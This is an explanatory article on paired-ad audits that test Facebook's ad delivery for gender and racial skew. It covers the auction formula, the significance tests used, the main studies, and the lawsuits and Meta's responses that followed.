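# Paired-ad audits of discrimination in Facebook's ad delivery

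## How Facebook decides who sees an ad, and how paired ads test it

A paired-ad audit is an experiment that outsiders can run on an advertising platform without seeing its software. Researchers buy two ads, aim both at the same people, run them at the same time with the same budget, and compare who saw each ad. A difference between the two groups, such as in the share of women or Black users, is called skew. Because the researchers didn't ask the platform to show the ads to different people, a skew too large to be chance points to something the platform did.

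Most of these audits concern Facebook. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice sued Facebook's parent company over housing ads. According to its complaint, *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Facebook had more than 223 million monthly users in the United States, and its advertising revenue for 2021 was about $114.9 billion. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) introduced the paired method and reported that Facebook steered job and housing ads by gender and race even when the advertiser addressed everyone equally. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) describes that study as a starting point for the government's lawsuit. The computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova worked on both papers, so this is partly the auditors' own view of their influence.

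### Targeting and delivery

Advertisers on Facebook choose which users are eligible to see an ad, using criteria such as age, location and interests. This is called targeting. Facebook then chooses which of the eligible users actually see the ad, and at what price, which is called ad delivery. In its complaint, the Justice Department calls these two groups the "Eligible Audience" and the "Actual Audience".

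An advertiser can also upload a list of named people, with phone numbers or addresses, instead of choosing from the menus of interests. Facebook matches the list to accounts and calls the result a Custom Audience. Auditors rely heavily on Custom Audiences because they give close control over who is eligible to see an ad.

Public concern began with targeting. Ali and colleagues recount that in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica placed housing ads that excluded users to whom Facebook had assigned certain "ethnic affinities". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook approved housing ads as early as October 2016 that excluded users it had labelled African American, Asian American or Spanish-dominant Hispanic. The next month the company said it would disable the option for housing. The department's complaint alleges that in November 2017 Facebook again approved rental ads with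 such exclusions, by then labelled "multicultural affinity".

Civil rights groups sued Facebook in March 2018, and a settlement a year later required it to remove a range of targeting options for housing, job and credit ads. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) lists the resulting limits: no targeting by gender, age or interests that appear to describe a protected group, and no location radius under 15 miles. These limits all concern how advertisers exclude people using options Facebook supplies, which left open how Facebook chooses who sees an ad when the advertiser excludes nobody.

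US law is stricter about housing and job ads than about ads for goods such as shoes. The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in housing, including housing ads, based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in employment, including job ads that show a preference by attributes such as gender or race. Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effect, without proof of intent. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online platforms from liability for content that others supply, such as the text and image of an advertiser's ad.

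The advertiser's part has since become harder to separate from the platform's. In an engineering post from December 2024, Meta described Advantage+, a suite of tools that automates audience targeting, budget allocation and bid adjustments. An advertiser who turns these tools on lets the platform do some of the targeting, which would make an audit's results harder to interpret. To avoid this kind of problem, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, switched off the option that lets a platform expand the audience.

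### One auction, step by step

Before any auction, the advertiser supplies the ad creative, meaning the image, headline and text. The advertiser also picks an objective, which is the result Facebook should maximise, such as people reached, clicks or job applications. An advertiser can set a daily or lifetime budget and let Facebook place the individual bids, with or without a cap on each one.

As a person scrolls toward a free slot in the feed, Facebook's software gathers the ads whose audience includes that person. A retrieval stage then cuts the candidates from tens of millions to a few thousand, according to Meta, and larger models rank those that remain. Retrieval is itself personalised, so an ad can be dropped for a given user before its bid has any effect.

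The remaining ads compete on a score that Meta calls total value:

Total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the desired action. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will take that action after seeing this ad. Multiplying the two turns a price per action into a price per showing. An employer who offers $10 for an application, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting one, is in effect offering one cent per showing. Ad quality is a score that draws on feedback, such as how often people hide the ad, and on signs of poor quality, such as sensational language. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta engineers, splits the same sum into an "advertiser bid", the money value of a single showing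 to the advertiser, and a "quality bid".

The ad with the highest total value wins, and the person sees it. Facebook reports both impressions, the number of times an ad was shown, and reach, the number of different people who saw it. One person who sees an ad three times adds three to its impressions and one to its reach.

The formula can produce different results for two people whom the advertiser treats alike. In a hypothetical case, an employer bids $10 per application for a job ad that both Ana and Ben are eligible to see. The software predicts that Ana is four times as likely as Ben to apply. In each of their feeds, the strongest rival ad has a total value of 3 cents.

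| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per application | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Estimated action rate | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Bid × estimated action rate | 4 cents | 1 cent |
| Ad quality | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Total value | 5 cents | 2 cents |
| Best rival ad | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| Does the job ad appear? | Yes | No |

Ben never learns of the vacancy, even though the employer wanted to reach him and offered as much for his application as for Ana's. The employer would have to bid more than $20 to win his slot. If estimates like Ana's are more common among women than among men in the audience, the ad will reach more women. This can happen even if the formula doesn't include gender, because the information the software uses to predict applications may differ between the sexes on average.

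Much therefore depends on the estimate. Facebook's explainer, quoted by Social Media Today, describes it as a prediction about a particular person, based on their behaviour on and off Facebook, the ad's content, the time of day and other factors. The system behind these predictions has since grown. Meta (2026) describes GEM, the foundation model now behind its ad recommendations, as training on ad content and records of user engagement. Its inputs include a user's activity history and location, and a numerical representation of the ad creative, including the picture.

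Accounts differ on which terms in an ad's total score depend on the individual user. The Facebook documentation that Ali and colleagues consulted in 2019 tied the estimated action rate to how users in general respond to an ad, and put the individual's likely interest under "ad quality and relevance". Meta later described the action rate as specific to the individual, and the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that ad quality has a personalised component too. An outside auditor can test for skew without settling this, since only the total decides the auction, but cannot tell which term produced any skew found.

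Platforms also try not to show one person several ads from the same advertiser in quick succession, and spread a budget over the day instead of spending it at once. Ali and colleagues found the exact mechanisms poorly documented. They also quote Facebook telling advertisers that an ad with a higher relevance score costs less to deliver. An ad that matches its audience well therefore wins more auctions and is shown more times for the same budget.

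### From paired testers to paired ads

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) traces matched-pair testing for discrimination to the 1970s, when social scientists, advocates and community organisers began sending real people through home searches. In the tests sponsored by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and described in its *Housing Discrimination*, one white tester and one Black, Hispanic or Asian tester contact the same housing provider about the same advertised home. The two are of the same gender and similar age, and both present themselves as clearly well qualified to rent or buy. Each separately records what happened, including every home the agent recommended or showed. If the white testers see more homes over many such visits, their finances cannot be the reason.

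Four national studies of this kind appeared in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. The first three each included about 3,000 to 4,000 tests and the last more than 8,000, according to Conversable Economist (2016), an economics blog. Researchers studying hiring developed a cheaper form, the correspondence study, in which they send employers fictional CVs instead of using actors. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) counts this approach among the forerunners of algorithm audits. A name that readers associate with a particular group can signal an applicant's race in place of a tester's appearance.

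A paired-ad audit runs a pair of ads on Facebook and observes which of the platform's real users receive each one. In a housing audit, the researcher fixes the applicant's race and observes what the agent offers, whereas an ad auditor fixes what is on offer and observes the gender or race of the people the platform picks to receive it. Imana and colleagues decided against creating pairs of fake users, one male and one female, to compare the ads each received, because such accounts take a lot of labour and most platforms forbid them.

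The two ads must have the same audience, budget, objective and running time, and differ only in the feature under test. An auditor might keep the text and swap the photograph, or keep the type of job and swap the employer. Auditors typically choose the feature because of a stereotype or an existing imbalance. If men hold most posts at one employer and women at another, an algorithm that has learned from past behaviour may send the first employer's ad to relatively more men, and the pair tests whether it does. Facebook reports the gender of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so auditors have used location as a stand-in for race.

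Paired testing in housing isolates how sellers and agents treat testers, but the testers' visits may not resemble those of real homeseekers. The National Academies Press' *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* raises this problem about the 1989 study, whose sample of advertised units may not have been representative. Ad audits have the same weakness because auditors choose their own jobs, images and employers. Ali and colleagues concede that their results cover only the ads they ran, not how Facebook delivers housing or job ads in general. A significant result in a pair is good evidence that the platform can skew an ad of that sort, but a few dozen pairs cannot show how often it does so across the millions of ads that others buy.

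### Why one lopsided audience proves little

The first researchers to look for discrimination in online ads did not use paired ads. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that Google searches for names given mostly to Black babies were more likely to bring up ads suggesting an arrest record than searches for names given mostly to white babies. In 2015 Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta reported that Google accounts with the gender set to female received fewer ads related to high-paying jobs. Both findings were statistically sound, but the researchers were observing ads that other people had bought, on terms they could not see. As Imana and colleagues point out, neither design could separate the effect of the platform's algorithm from other possible contributors, such as competition among advertisers and the activity of users.

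Auditors who buy an ad themselves know how it was targeted, but a skewed audience can still have several causes. Suppose an auditor runs a single job ad, open to everyone, and 60% of the people who see it are men. More men than women may have been online that afternoon, or rival bids may have affected who saw the ad. In the invented auction above, if a cosmetics company raises the best competing total value in Ana's feed from 3 cents to 6, the job ad loses her too, even though neither the ad nor the software's estimate of Ana has changed. If advertisers in general pay more to reach women, a job ad with a modest budget will be shown mostly to men.

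An audience can be uneven even when the auditor uploads a list with equal numbers of men and women, because Facebook matches only some of the people on the list to accounts. If women are harder to match than men, the eligible audience leans male before any auction takes place, and the auditor cannot see the imbalance. When Ali and colleagues uploaded lists of one million randomly generated phone numbers, Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each. Imana and colleagues uploaded names and ZIP codes, and Facebook did not disclose how many it matched.

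Running a second ad at the same time controls for all of these. Let *o* be the share of women among the eligible people who are online, which only the platform knows. If the platform's choices are neutral between the two ads, crowd and competition will affect both equally, and their audiences will have the same share of women. The auditor can observe those shares, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and compare them. If both audiences are 40% female, there is no skew, even though 40% is less than half. If one is 40% female and the other 52%, the skew is 12 percentage points, and neither the time of day nor the match rate can explain it, because both ads faced the same conditions. For the same reason, Imana and colleagues argue that a single ad's delivery figures cannot show that a platform's delivery is unbiased either.

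This holds only if outside conditions affect both ads equally. The simplest safeguard is to run the ads at the same time. If one runs in the morning and the other in the evening, different people are online, and subtracting one result from the other no longer cancels out the outside conditions. A subtler risk is that two ads aimed at the same people bid against each other. Ali and colleagues guarded against this in some experiments by giving each ad its own randomly drawn audience. They then repeated some of those experiments on all US users, where their ads could compete, and found equivalent skews, so they concluded that this competition matters little.

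Paired ads also cannot detect bias that affects both ads equally. If an algorithm withheld every job ad from women to the same degree, both ads in a pair would lose the same share of women and the difference between them would be zero. A null result therefore means only that the platform treated these two ads alike, not that its ad delivery is fair.

### Telling skew from chance

Two identical ads would still not reach exactly the same share of women, just as two runs of a hundred coin tosses rarely give the same number of heads. Housing researchers had the same difficulty. In some of their studies they sent three testers to each address, two of them of the same race, and *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* explains the purpose: the difference between the two same-race testers is a direct measure of random variation in treatment. Ad auditors usually rely on a formula, the Z-test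 for a difference in proportions:

Z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[ *s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of women among the people each ad reached, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people each ad reached, and *s* is the share of women in the two audiences combined. The numerator is the skew, and the denominator is the typical difference that chance alone would produce in audiences of this size, so Z is the skew as a multiple of that difference.

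If one ad reaches 1,000 people, 520 of them women, and its partner reaches 1,000 people, 440 of them women, the shares of women are 0.52 and 0.44. Together the audiences contain 960 women among 2,000 people, so *s* is 0.48. The denominator is √(0.48 × 0.52 × 0.002), or about 0.0223. Dividing the difference of 0.08 by 0.0223 gives a Z of about 3.6, well above the threshold of 1.96 that Imana and colleagues use. If there were no skew, Z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in only about one in twenty experiments.

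The same percentages would be much weaker evidence of a difference in smaller audiences. With 100 people per ad, 52 women against 44 gives a Z of only 1.1. With 340 per ad, close to the smallest number of impressions in the 2021 study, the same percentages give a Z of about 2.1, which passes the 1.96 threshold but fails the stricter 2.576 that Ali and colleagues apply. If there were no real difference, a pair would pass the stricter threshold about once in a hundred times. In very large audiences, even a small gap can be significant. With 100,000 people per ad, a gap of half a percentage point between two roughly balanced audiences passes at 1.96, so a reader needs to know the size of the gap as well as whether it is significant.

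Ali and colleagues also draw a 99% confidence interval around each ad's share, a range that allows for random error, and they emphasise the pairs whose intervals do not overlap. This is cautious, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the Z-test shows a clear difference. That happens in the worked example, where the intervals run from about 47.9% to 56.0% and from about 40.0% to 48.1%. Overlapping intervals therefore do not prove that two audiences were alike.

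An auditor who runs many pairs will also get some false alarms. Among twenty pairs with no skew, one on average will cross 1.96 by chance. Ali and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows, and report that their results remained significant.

The formula also assumes that each observation is independent of the others, which the auditor has to take on trust. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that only the platform could verify this, because only the platform knows whom it showed the ads to. The 2019 study counted reach, in which each person appears once per ad. The 2021 study counted impressions, so a woman who was shown an ad four times counts as four women. Such repeats make a sample look larger than it is and push Z upwards, so a result that only just passes the threshold deserves more caution when it is based on impressions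 than when it is based on reach.

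## The case that the delivery algorithm discriminates

A Z-test can show that two ads reached different audiences, but not why they did, or whether the difference wronged anyone. To get from a statistical result to a charge of discrimination, the auditors rely on an argument:

1. The advertiser targeted neutrally, so that men and women, or Black and white users, were equally eligible to see both ads.
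2. The two ads faced the same people, at the same hours, against the same competing advertisers.
3. Their audiences still differed by more than chance would explain.
4. Only the content of the ads differed, so the platform's handling of that content made the difference.
5. When the ads are for jobs or housing, the people who don't see them lose an opportunity.

Two ads that run side by side compete against the same rivals in Facebook's ad auctions, so if the software filtered and scored them identically for every person, they would win the same auctions, apart from luck. If their audiences differ, the software must have treated them differently for at least some people. The advertiser gave both ads the same budget and left the individual bids to Facebook, so any numbers that differed between the ads came from Facebook's calculations. High prices for reaching women can widen a difference in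 audience that those calculations create, but cannot create one by themselves.

In a federal lawsuit, Facebook's lawyers described advertisers as "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Upturn (2018), a Washington nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, disputed this in a court brief. It quoted an archived Facebook help page, which explained that if men produced more of the desired actions at a lower cost than women, Facebook would "automatically spend more of your budget on the men". Upturn also reported a small test from June 2018, in which it bought one ad for a bus-driving job, open to all US users over 18. Facebook showed the ad to about 10,200 people, 80% of them men. Upturn ran no paired ad for comparison, so the cause can't be determined from this figure alone. Two of Upturn's staff then joined the team behind the 2019 study, which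 ran many ads at once.

### Eleven jobs, one audience

Ali and colleagues wrote ads for eleven jobs: lawyer, doctor, nurse, AI developer, taxi driver, janitor, lumberjack, secretary, preschool teacher, supermarket clerk and restaurant cashier. Each ad had a headline and text that a real employer might use, and linked to the matching category of vacancies on a real job site. The team made five versions of each ad, with stock photographs showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people.

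All the ads ran at the same time for 24 hours, with the same bidding strategy. The objective was Traffic, under which Facebook looks for people who will click through to a website. The audience came from a list of about 1.8 million North Carolina voters, half of them white and half Black. Facebook reported the gender of the people it reached, and the team estimated their race from the region where Facebook showed the ad.

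The five lumber ads together reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the five janitor ads reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. The same women were eligible to see both the lumber ads and the supermarket ads. Every job's ads pictured the same mix of people, so the race or sex of the person pictured cannot explain the differences between jobs.

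Ali and colleagues pooled the five versions of each ad and compared every pair of jobs by gender and again by race. Eleven jobs make 55 pairs, so the Bonferroni correction divides the accepted 1% risk of a false alarm by 55, giving about 0.02%, and raises the necessary Z from 2.576 to about 3.7. Most of the comparisons met this threshold. The argument does not require every pair of jobs to have different audiences, and chance is not a credible explanation for gaps of 50 points or more.

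The race figures for these job ads are less reliable than the gender figures. Facebook reported gender directly, but the team had to infer race from where the ads were shown, which Facebook reported by Designated Market Area (DMA), a type of US media region. All the white voters on the list came from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham DMAs, and all the Black voters from four others, including Charlotte and Greensboro. If taxi work appealed more to people around Charlotte, whatever their race, the taxi ads would appear to favour Black users.

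### Housing ads and two mirror-image audiences

The team removed the regional problem when it tested housing ads. The ads offered homes to rent or to buy, and their wording and pictures suggested either a luxury property or a cheap one in need of repair. Each ad linked to real listings in North Carolina. The team also ran a baseline ad that had no housing content and linked to google.com. All the ads ran for 12 hours with the Traffic objective.

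Each ad ran to two audiences, both drawn from lists of 400,000 white and 400,000 Black voters, with nobody on both lists. In one audience the white voters came from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham regions and the Black voters from the other four. In the other audience the team reversed this. An invented example shows how the reversal separates an effect of region from an effect of race:

| What affects delivery | White share, original audience | White share, mirror image | White share, both combined |
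|---|---|---|---|
| The ad does better around Charlotte, among both races | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| The ad does better among white users, in both regions | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A regional preference lowers the white share in one audience and raises it in the other, so it cancels out when the two are combined. A difference by race moves the share in the same direction in both audiences, so it remains in the combined result.

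With this safeguard in place, the estimated white share still ranged from about 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses to buy, a skew of 22 percentage points. All the housing ads reached more Black users than white users even though the lists were evenly split, but only the gap between the ads counts as skew. The ads at the two ends of the range differed both in price and in whether the home was for rent or for sale, so neither difference can be singled out as the cause of the gap. An earlier version of the paper reported a much wider range, from over 85% white to about 35%, for ads that also differed in whether the picture showed a Black family, a white family or no family.

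The U.S. Department of Justice later ran its own housing tests, using real, randomly selected ads for single-family homes in two adjacent towns in the Southern District of New York. One town was more than 60% African American, and the other was more than 90% white. The department placed over 150 ads, targeting equal numbers of Black and white users who lived near the towns but not in them and were similar in income, sex and age. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times and, according to the complaint, steered ads for the mostly white town towards white users and ads for the mostly Black town towards Black users.

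Matching people on income answers the objection, left open by the 2019 housing ads, that Black and white users in the audience may have differed in what they could afford. The department also alleges that further tests ruled out users' expressed interest in living in one of the towns as the cause. However, its complaint gives no percentages, describing the steering only as substantial and highly statistically significant, and the parties settled before the tests could be examined at trial.

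### From skew to discrimination

Ali and colleagues distinguish skew from discrimination. They ran three ads for lists of the previous year's best albums, again with identical targeting. The audience was 45% white for a general top 30, 80% white for country music and 13% white for hip-hop. If musical tastes differ that much between the two groups, they write, one could argue that Facebook's system was working as intended. They do not judge skew in general. An ad for cosmetics that reaches mostly women may reinforce a stereotype, but is unlikely to break the law. They call the skew in their job and housing ads "potentially discriminatory in a legal sense", but do not conclude that Facebook discriminated.

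The researchers claim skew only in their own ads, though they add that skew this large strongly suggests that real employers' ads are skewed too. Ordinary advertisers' ads provide some evidence for this. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, recounts that in 2019 ProPublica found construction job ads going to an audience that was 87% male, although the company had not targeted by gender. A construction workers' union bought ads that featured women, and Facebook still delivered them to an audience two-thirds male. These ads were not paired with comparison ads, so they are weak evidence of what caused the imbalance, but they show that ordinary ads can also reach lopsided audiences.

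Whether skewed ad delivery is discrimination depends on what people lose when they don't see an ad. In a court brief supporting a user who had sued Facebook, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2020) argued that users barter their personal data for a social network and personalised ads. If Facebook shows some users fewer valuable opportunities because of their race, gender or age, the Committee argued, they get an inferior product in exchange for the same data. Facebook's defence was that it shows people the ads likely to interest them most. The Committee replied that Facebook was giving users what it thought "a demographic stereotype wants".

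On this view, a woman who would happily work in a lumber yard is less likely to see an ad for the job because most women don't want it. Brody, who led the legal team that developed a later lawsuit against Meta, compares Facebook's defence with one that the Supreme Court rejected in a 1950 case about segregated railway dining. The railway had pointed to low demand from Black passengers. The court held that it was no answer to a passenger refused service that "on the average, persons like him are served". Brody argues that women's relatively low interest in a job likewise cannot justify steering the ad away from women who would want it.

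The comparison fits best if Facebook treats people as average members of their group, which the audits cannot show. Auditors see totals, such as the share of women among the people an ad reached. An audience that is 90% male could result from software that rates all women as poor prospects, or from software that rates each person on their own past behaviour, if few women have shown an interest in forestry. In the second case, a woman who had shown that interest might well see the ad, and the harm would fall mainly on women who would have been interested but whose past behaviour gave no sign of it. That harm could still be serious, since a person looking to change careers may have no record of interest in the new one.

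Advertisers have always chosen media with particular readers in mind, so the auditors also have to explain why Facebook is different. Ali and colleagues give three reasons:

- An employer who wants a broad audience can buy space in a newspaper with a broad readership and be confident of reaching it. On Facebook, the same employer may reach only a narrow part of the audience it chose.
- A reader can pick up a magazine meant for someone else. A Facebook user has no easy way to find out which ads the software has withheld, and can remove some of the interests Facebook has inferred but not its guesses about what they would dislike.
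- Journalists and the public can inspect newspaper ads and notice when something is wrong. Most ads on Facebook escape that kind of scrutiny, because outsiders cannot see who received them.

In housing, skewed ad delivery can harm neighbourhoods as well as individual users. The Justice Department argues that the platform helps to keep neighbourhoods segregated if it shows ads for homes in white neighbourhoods mainly to white people and ads for homes in Black neighbourhoods mainly to Black people.

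### Where the argument is open to attack

The eleven jobs called for very different qualifications. A doctor or lawyer needs years of training, and if more men than women in the audience had the right degree, a system that looked for qualified applicants would show the ad to more men. Imana and colleagues point out that US law lets employers show a preference based on "bona fide occupational qualifications" (requirements necessary to do the job), and that platforms could use this as a defence. For that reason, they designed their 2021 audit around pairs of jobs with similar requirements. The objection is weaker for supermarket cashiers and janitors, since neither job usually demands much formal training. But the 2019 study did not measure its audience's qualifications, so it cannot show how much of the skew is due to them.

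The ads also differed in several ways at once. An ad for a taxi driver and one for a nurse had different headlines, text, photographs and links. This made them realistic, and the results support the claim that something about an ad's content affects how Facebook delivers it, but Ali and colleagues could not say which feature was responsible. An employer worried about reaching too few women would not learn from the experiment whether to change the picture or the text.

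The advertiser's neutrality is also debatable. The researchers made men and women equally eligible, but they chose the Traffic objective, which directs Facebook to seek clicks. If men click on lumber ads more often than women do, Facebook could say that it did what the advertiser asked. Korolova told The Intercept (2021) that past user behaviour might cause skew. But if the skew persists when an advertiser has clearly asked for something else, she said, the company "may be overruling advertiser desires for broad and diverse outreach", to the long-run benefit of its own business. Her argument is stronger when an advertiser asks Facebook to reach as many people as possible than when it asks for clicks, as the researchers did with the 2019 job and housing ads.

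Even if Facebook's software caused the difference, it may have been responding to users' own reactions to an ad, or predicting from the ad's content who would react before anyone had seen it. Ali and colleagues tested the second possibility separately with altered images. These objections make it uncertain whether Facebook had a lawful reason for the difference and how much of it Facebook can blame on its users and advertisers, but they don't invalidate the paired comparison itself.

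### Why limits on targeting may not help

Days after the 2019 settlement that limited ad targeting on Facebook, the American Civil Liberties Union, one of the groups behind it, said that "there is more work to be done" (ACLU, 2019). It noted that the settlement required Facebook to study and report on algorithmic bias. HUD charged Facebook with housing discrimination the same day as the ACLU's statement. It alleged that Facebook used people's protected characteristics to decide who would see an ad, whether the advertiser wanted a broad audience or a narrow one.

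The job and housing ads in the 2019 study used none of the exclusions that the settlement removed, yet their audiences were still skewed. According to the Justice Department, the settlement did not require Facebook to change its ad delivery. The department also alleges that Facebook recognised in 2018 that its delivery algorithms would reintroduce the bias even if the company removed protected characteristics from its targeting tools. In a later article, *Holding Facebook Accountable for Digital Redlining*, the ACLU called the targeting changes a step in the right direction but said that the delivery algorithm "continues to be biased".

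Ali and colleagues go further and argue that limits on targeting could make delivery matter more. An advertiser who can no longer target a narrow group has to choose a larger audience, which gives Facebook more people to choose from. Upturn's bus-driver ad was open to more than 200 million users and reached about one in 20,000 of them, so Facebook's software did nearly all of the selecting. The Justice Department quotes Facebook telling advertisers that targeting broadly means mostly relying on its delivery system to find the best people for an ad.

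One of the team's image tests gives some support for this. Two sets of ads differed by about 3 percentage points in the share of men they reached when the audience was a few hundred thousand users, and by about 15 points when the team repeated the test on all US users. But this was a single comparison using nearly invisible pictures, and the study did not examine whether real employers and landlords responded to the new limits by choosing larger audiences. The claim that targeting limits leave delivery untouched is therefore better supported than the claim that they strengthen its effect.

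Past exclusions may also still affect delivery after advertisers can no longer make them. The Justice Department alleges that Facebook's algorithms still had access to records of who had engaged with housing ads before 2019. People whom advertisers had excluded could not click on ads they never received, so the software was likely to underestimate their interest and keep showing them fewer housing ads than people who had been able to click.

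If the auditors are right, a remedy has to change delivery itself. Ali and colleagues suggest that Facebook could switch off its optimisation for some ads and show them to a random sample of the eligible audience, or move job and housing ads into a separate listing service that users can search. They also suggest that it could let advertisers set their own demographic goals where the law allows, or require its algorithms to meet a chosen standard of fairness. Switching off the predictions might not be enough if the auction remained, because other advertisers would still pay more to reach some groups than others.

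## How Facebook and other platforms have answered

Facebook has answered the audits mostly in short statements to reporters. More of its reasoning appears in company posts, its dealings with regulators and a civil rights audit it paid for. The paired-ad audits test how the platform delivers an ad after the advertiser has set it up, but several of Facebook's arguments are about what advertisers do.

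### Advertisers choose the audience

When housing groups sued Facebook in March 2018, its spokesman Joe Osborne called the lawsuit "without merit" and said discrimination had no place on the site. According to ProPublica, Facebook also told HUD that advertisers, not the company, were responsible for targeting. Facebook's lawyers made a similar argument in court.

This was a natural reply to the complaints of the time, which were about exclusions that an advertiser had to select, although Facebook had supplied the options. The argument can also extend to delivery, because an employer who illustrates every vacancy with a photograph of men, or who asks only for cheap clicks, has some influence on who sees the ads. Its strength depends on how much of the final audience follows from the advertiser's own choices, and how much the platform's calculations add when the targeting is neutral.

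### "No evidence"

HUD charged Facebook with housing discrimination on 28 March 2019, after investigating a complaint that its own secretary had filed the previous August (HUD, 2019). The charge covered ad delivery as well as targeting. Facebook said it was surprised, and told ProPublica that HUD "had no evidence and finding that our AI systems discriminate against people", a more categorical statement than any it made about the later audits.

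The remark was about what HUD could prove, but Facebook had withheld some of the data HUD might have used as proof. A Facebook spokesperson told ProPublica that the company had declined, for privacy reasons, to give HUD data on who was actually seeing ads. In Axios' *HUD files charges against Facebook over ad discrimination* (2019), a spokesperson said talks broke down because HUD insisted on sensitive information, such as user data, "without adequate safeguards". HUD's spokesman would not give the agency's version, saying that both sides had to keep the negotiations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether HUD asked for too much or Facebook offered too little. HUD did not have the delivery records it needed to check Facebook's claim about its software.

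Six days after the charge, Ali and colleagues published the first version of their audit, which supplied evidence of skew from outside the company.

### Rules and limits on targeting

Facebook also argued that it was already dealing with discrimination. On 19 March 2019, the day it settled with civil rights groups, its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote in a post that company policy already barred advertisers from using its tools to discriminate, and that Facebook had removed thousands of targeting categories related to race, religion and other protected traits. "But we can do better," she wrote, before describing the new limits on targeting. Nextgov's *HUD Sues Facebook For Violating Fair Housing Rules With Targeted Ads* (2019) quotes the post.

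Relman Colfax's *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, published in July 2020, records that from late August 2019 Facebook required every advertiser to certify that it would follow the non-discrimination policy. From December 2019, anyone placing a US housing, job or credit ad had to use a separate process with fewer targeting options. That month Facebook also opened a public library of active US housing ads that anyone can search without an account. The library partly answers the complaint that users cannot find ads the software has not shown them, but they still have to search for ads that the people Facebook selects see without searching.

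Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, still uses this argument. In 2024 a spokesperson responded to an audit of college ads partly by noting that Meta's standards forbid advertisers to discriminate. Another spokesperson, Ashley Settle, answered criticism of its job ads in Europe by telling CNN that the company applies "targeting restrictions to advertisers", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

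Relman Colfax cites an early sign that audiences might still divide by race or gender even when every advertiser obeys the rules. Facebook had replaced a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers with a version that ignored age, gender, ZIP code and Facebook group membership. In December 2019, researchers at Northeastern University and Upturn reported that the new version could still produce biased audiences. Their study examined a tool for building audiences, so it is only indirect evidence about delivery.

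### People see the ads that interest them

Facebook mainly defends delivery itself by saying that it tries to show people relevant ads. Ali and colleagues quote it telling advertisers that it tries to show people the ads "most pertinent to them". It gave a similar defence in April 2021 in response to Imana and colleagues, who had found that Facebook showed an ad for Domino's delivery drivers to a higher proportion of men than a similar ad for Instacart. Spokesmen told several news outlets, in almost identical words, that the system uses many signals to try to show people "ads they will be most interested in". They added that the company understood the concerns raised in the study.

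Relevance also saves advertisers money. In the invented auction described earlier, Ana was four times as likely as Ben to apply for a job. Suppose an employer has $300 and each showing costs 3 cents, which buys 10,000 showings. If all of them go to people like Ana, the employer can expect 40 applications at $7.50 each. If half go to people like Ben, it can expect 25, at $12 each. A rule that forced the platform to split the showings equally would leave this employer with 15 fewer applications.

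In its statements, Facebook refers to individual people and does not say that men and women want different jobs. But if interests differ on average between groups, ads that follow individual interests will reach unequal audiences, and forcing equal shares would show some people ads they don't want in place of ads they do. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue this about their music ads.

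For job ads, the defence depends on whether the software estimates the right thing and does so accurately for individuals. Aleksandra Korolova, who worked on both audits, told DW in 2021 that users had not said they were interested, and that Facebook had decided this "on behalf of the user". In 2024 she told The Intercept that outsiders can't distinguish a person's true preference from a bias in the historical data, or from a tendency to click that has little to do with what the person would do offline. She argued that Facebook should have to prove its delivery reflects real preferences, since only the company could.

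Past clicks may also reflect which ads Facebook showed people. Reporting on the 2019 audit, The Intercept argued that women might click on ads for secretarial work because those are the ads Facebook shows them. Facebook could test for this by showing some ads at random and comparing the responses with its predictions. An outside advertiser can't run this test directly because it never sees the predictions.

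Korolova also has an objection based on values and law, which would hold even if the estimates were accurate. She told The Intercept that society has decided some kinds of advertising are too important to let historical trends shape who gets an opportunity next. Her example was withholding ads for homes in white neighbourhoods from Black buyers, which is illegal whatever the historical pattern of demand.

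Imana and colleagues also ran the same kinds of paired job ads on LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, and did not detect skew by gender. Ashvin Kannan, a vice president of engineering at LinkedIn, said the results "align with our own internal review of our job ads ecosystem", according to a Reuters report carried by Gadgets 360 (2021). Kannan's remark gives no figures from that review, so it is unclear whether LinkedIn's records show equally balanced delivery across the job ads that ordinary employers buy.

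### Test ads, real ads and access to data

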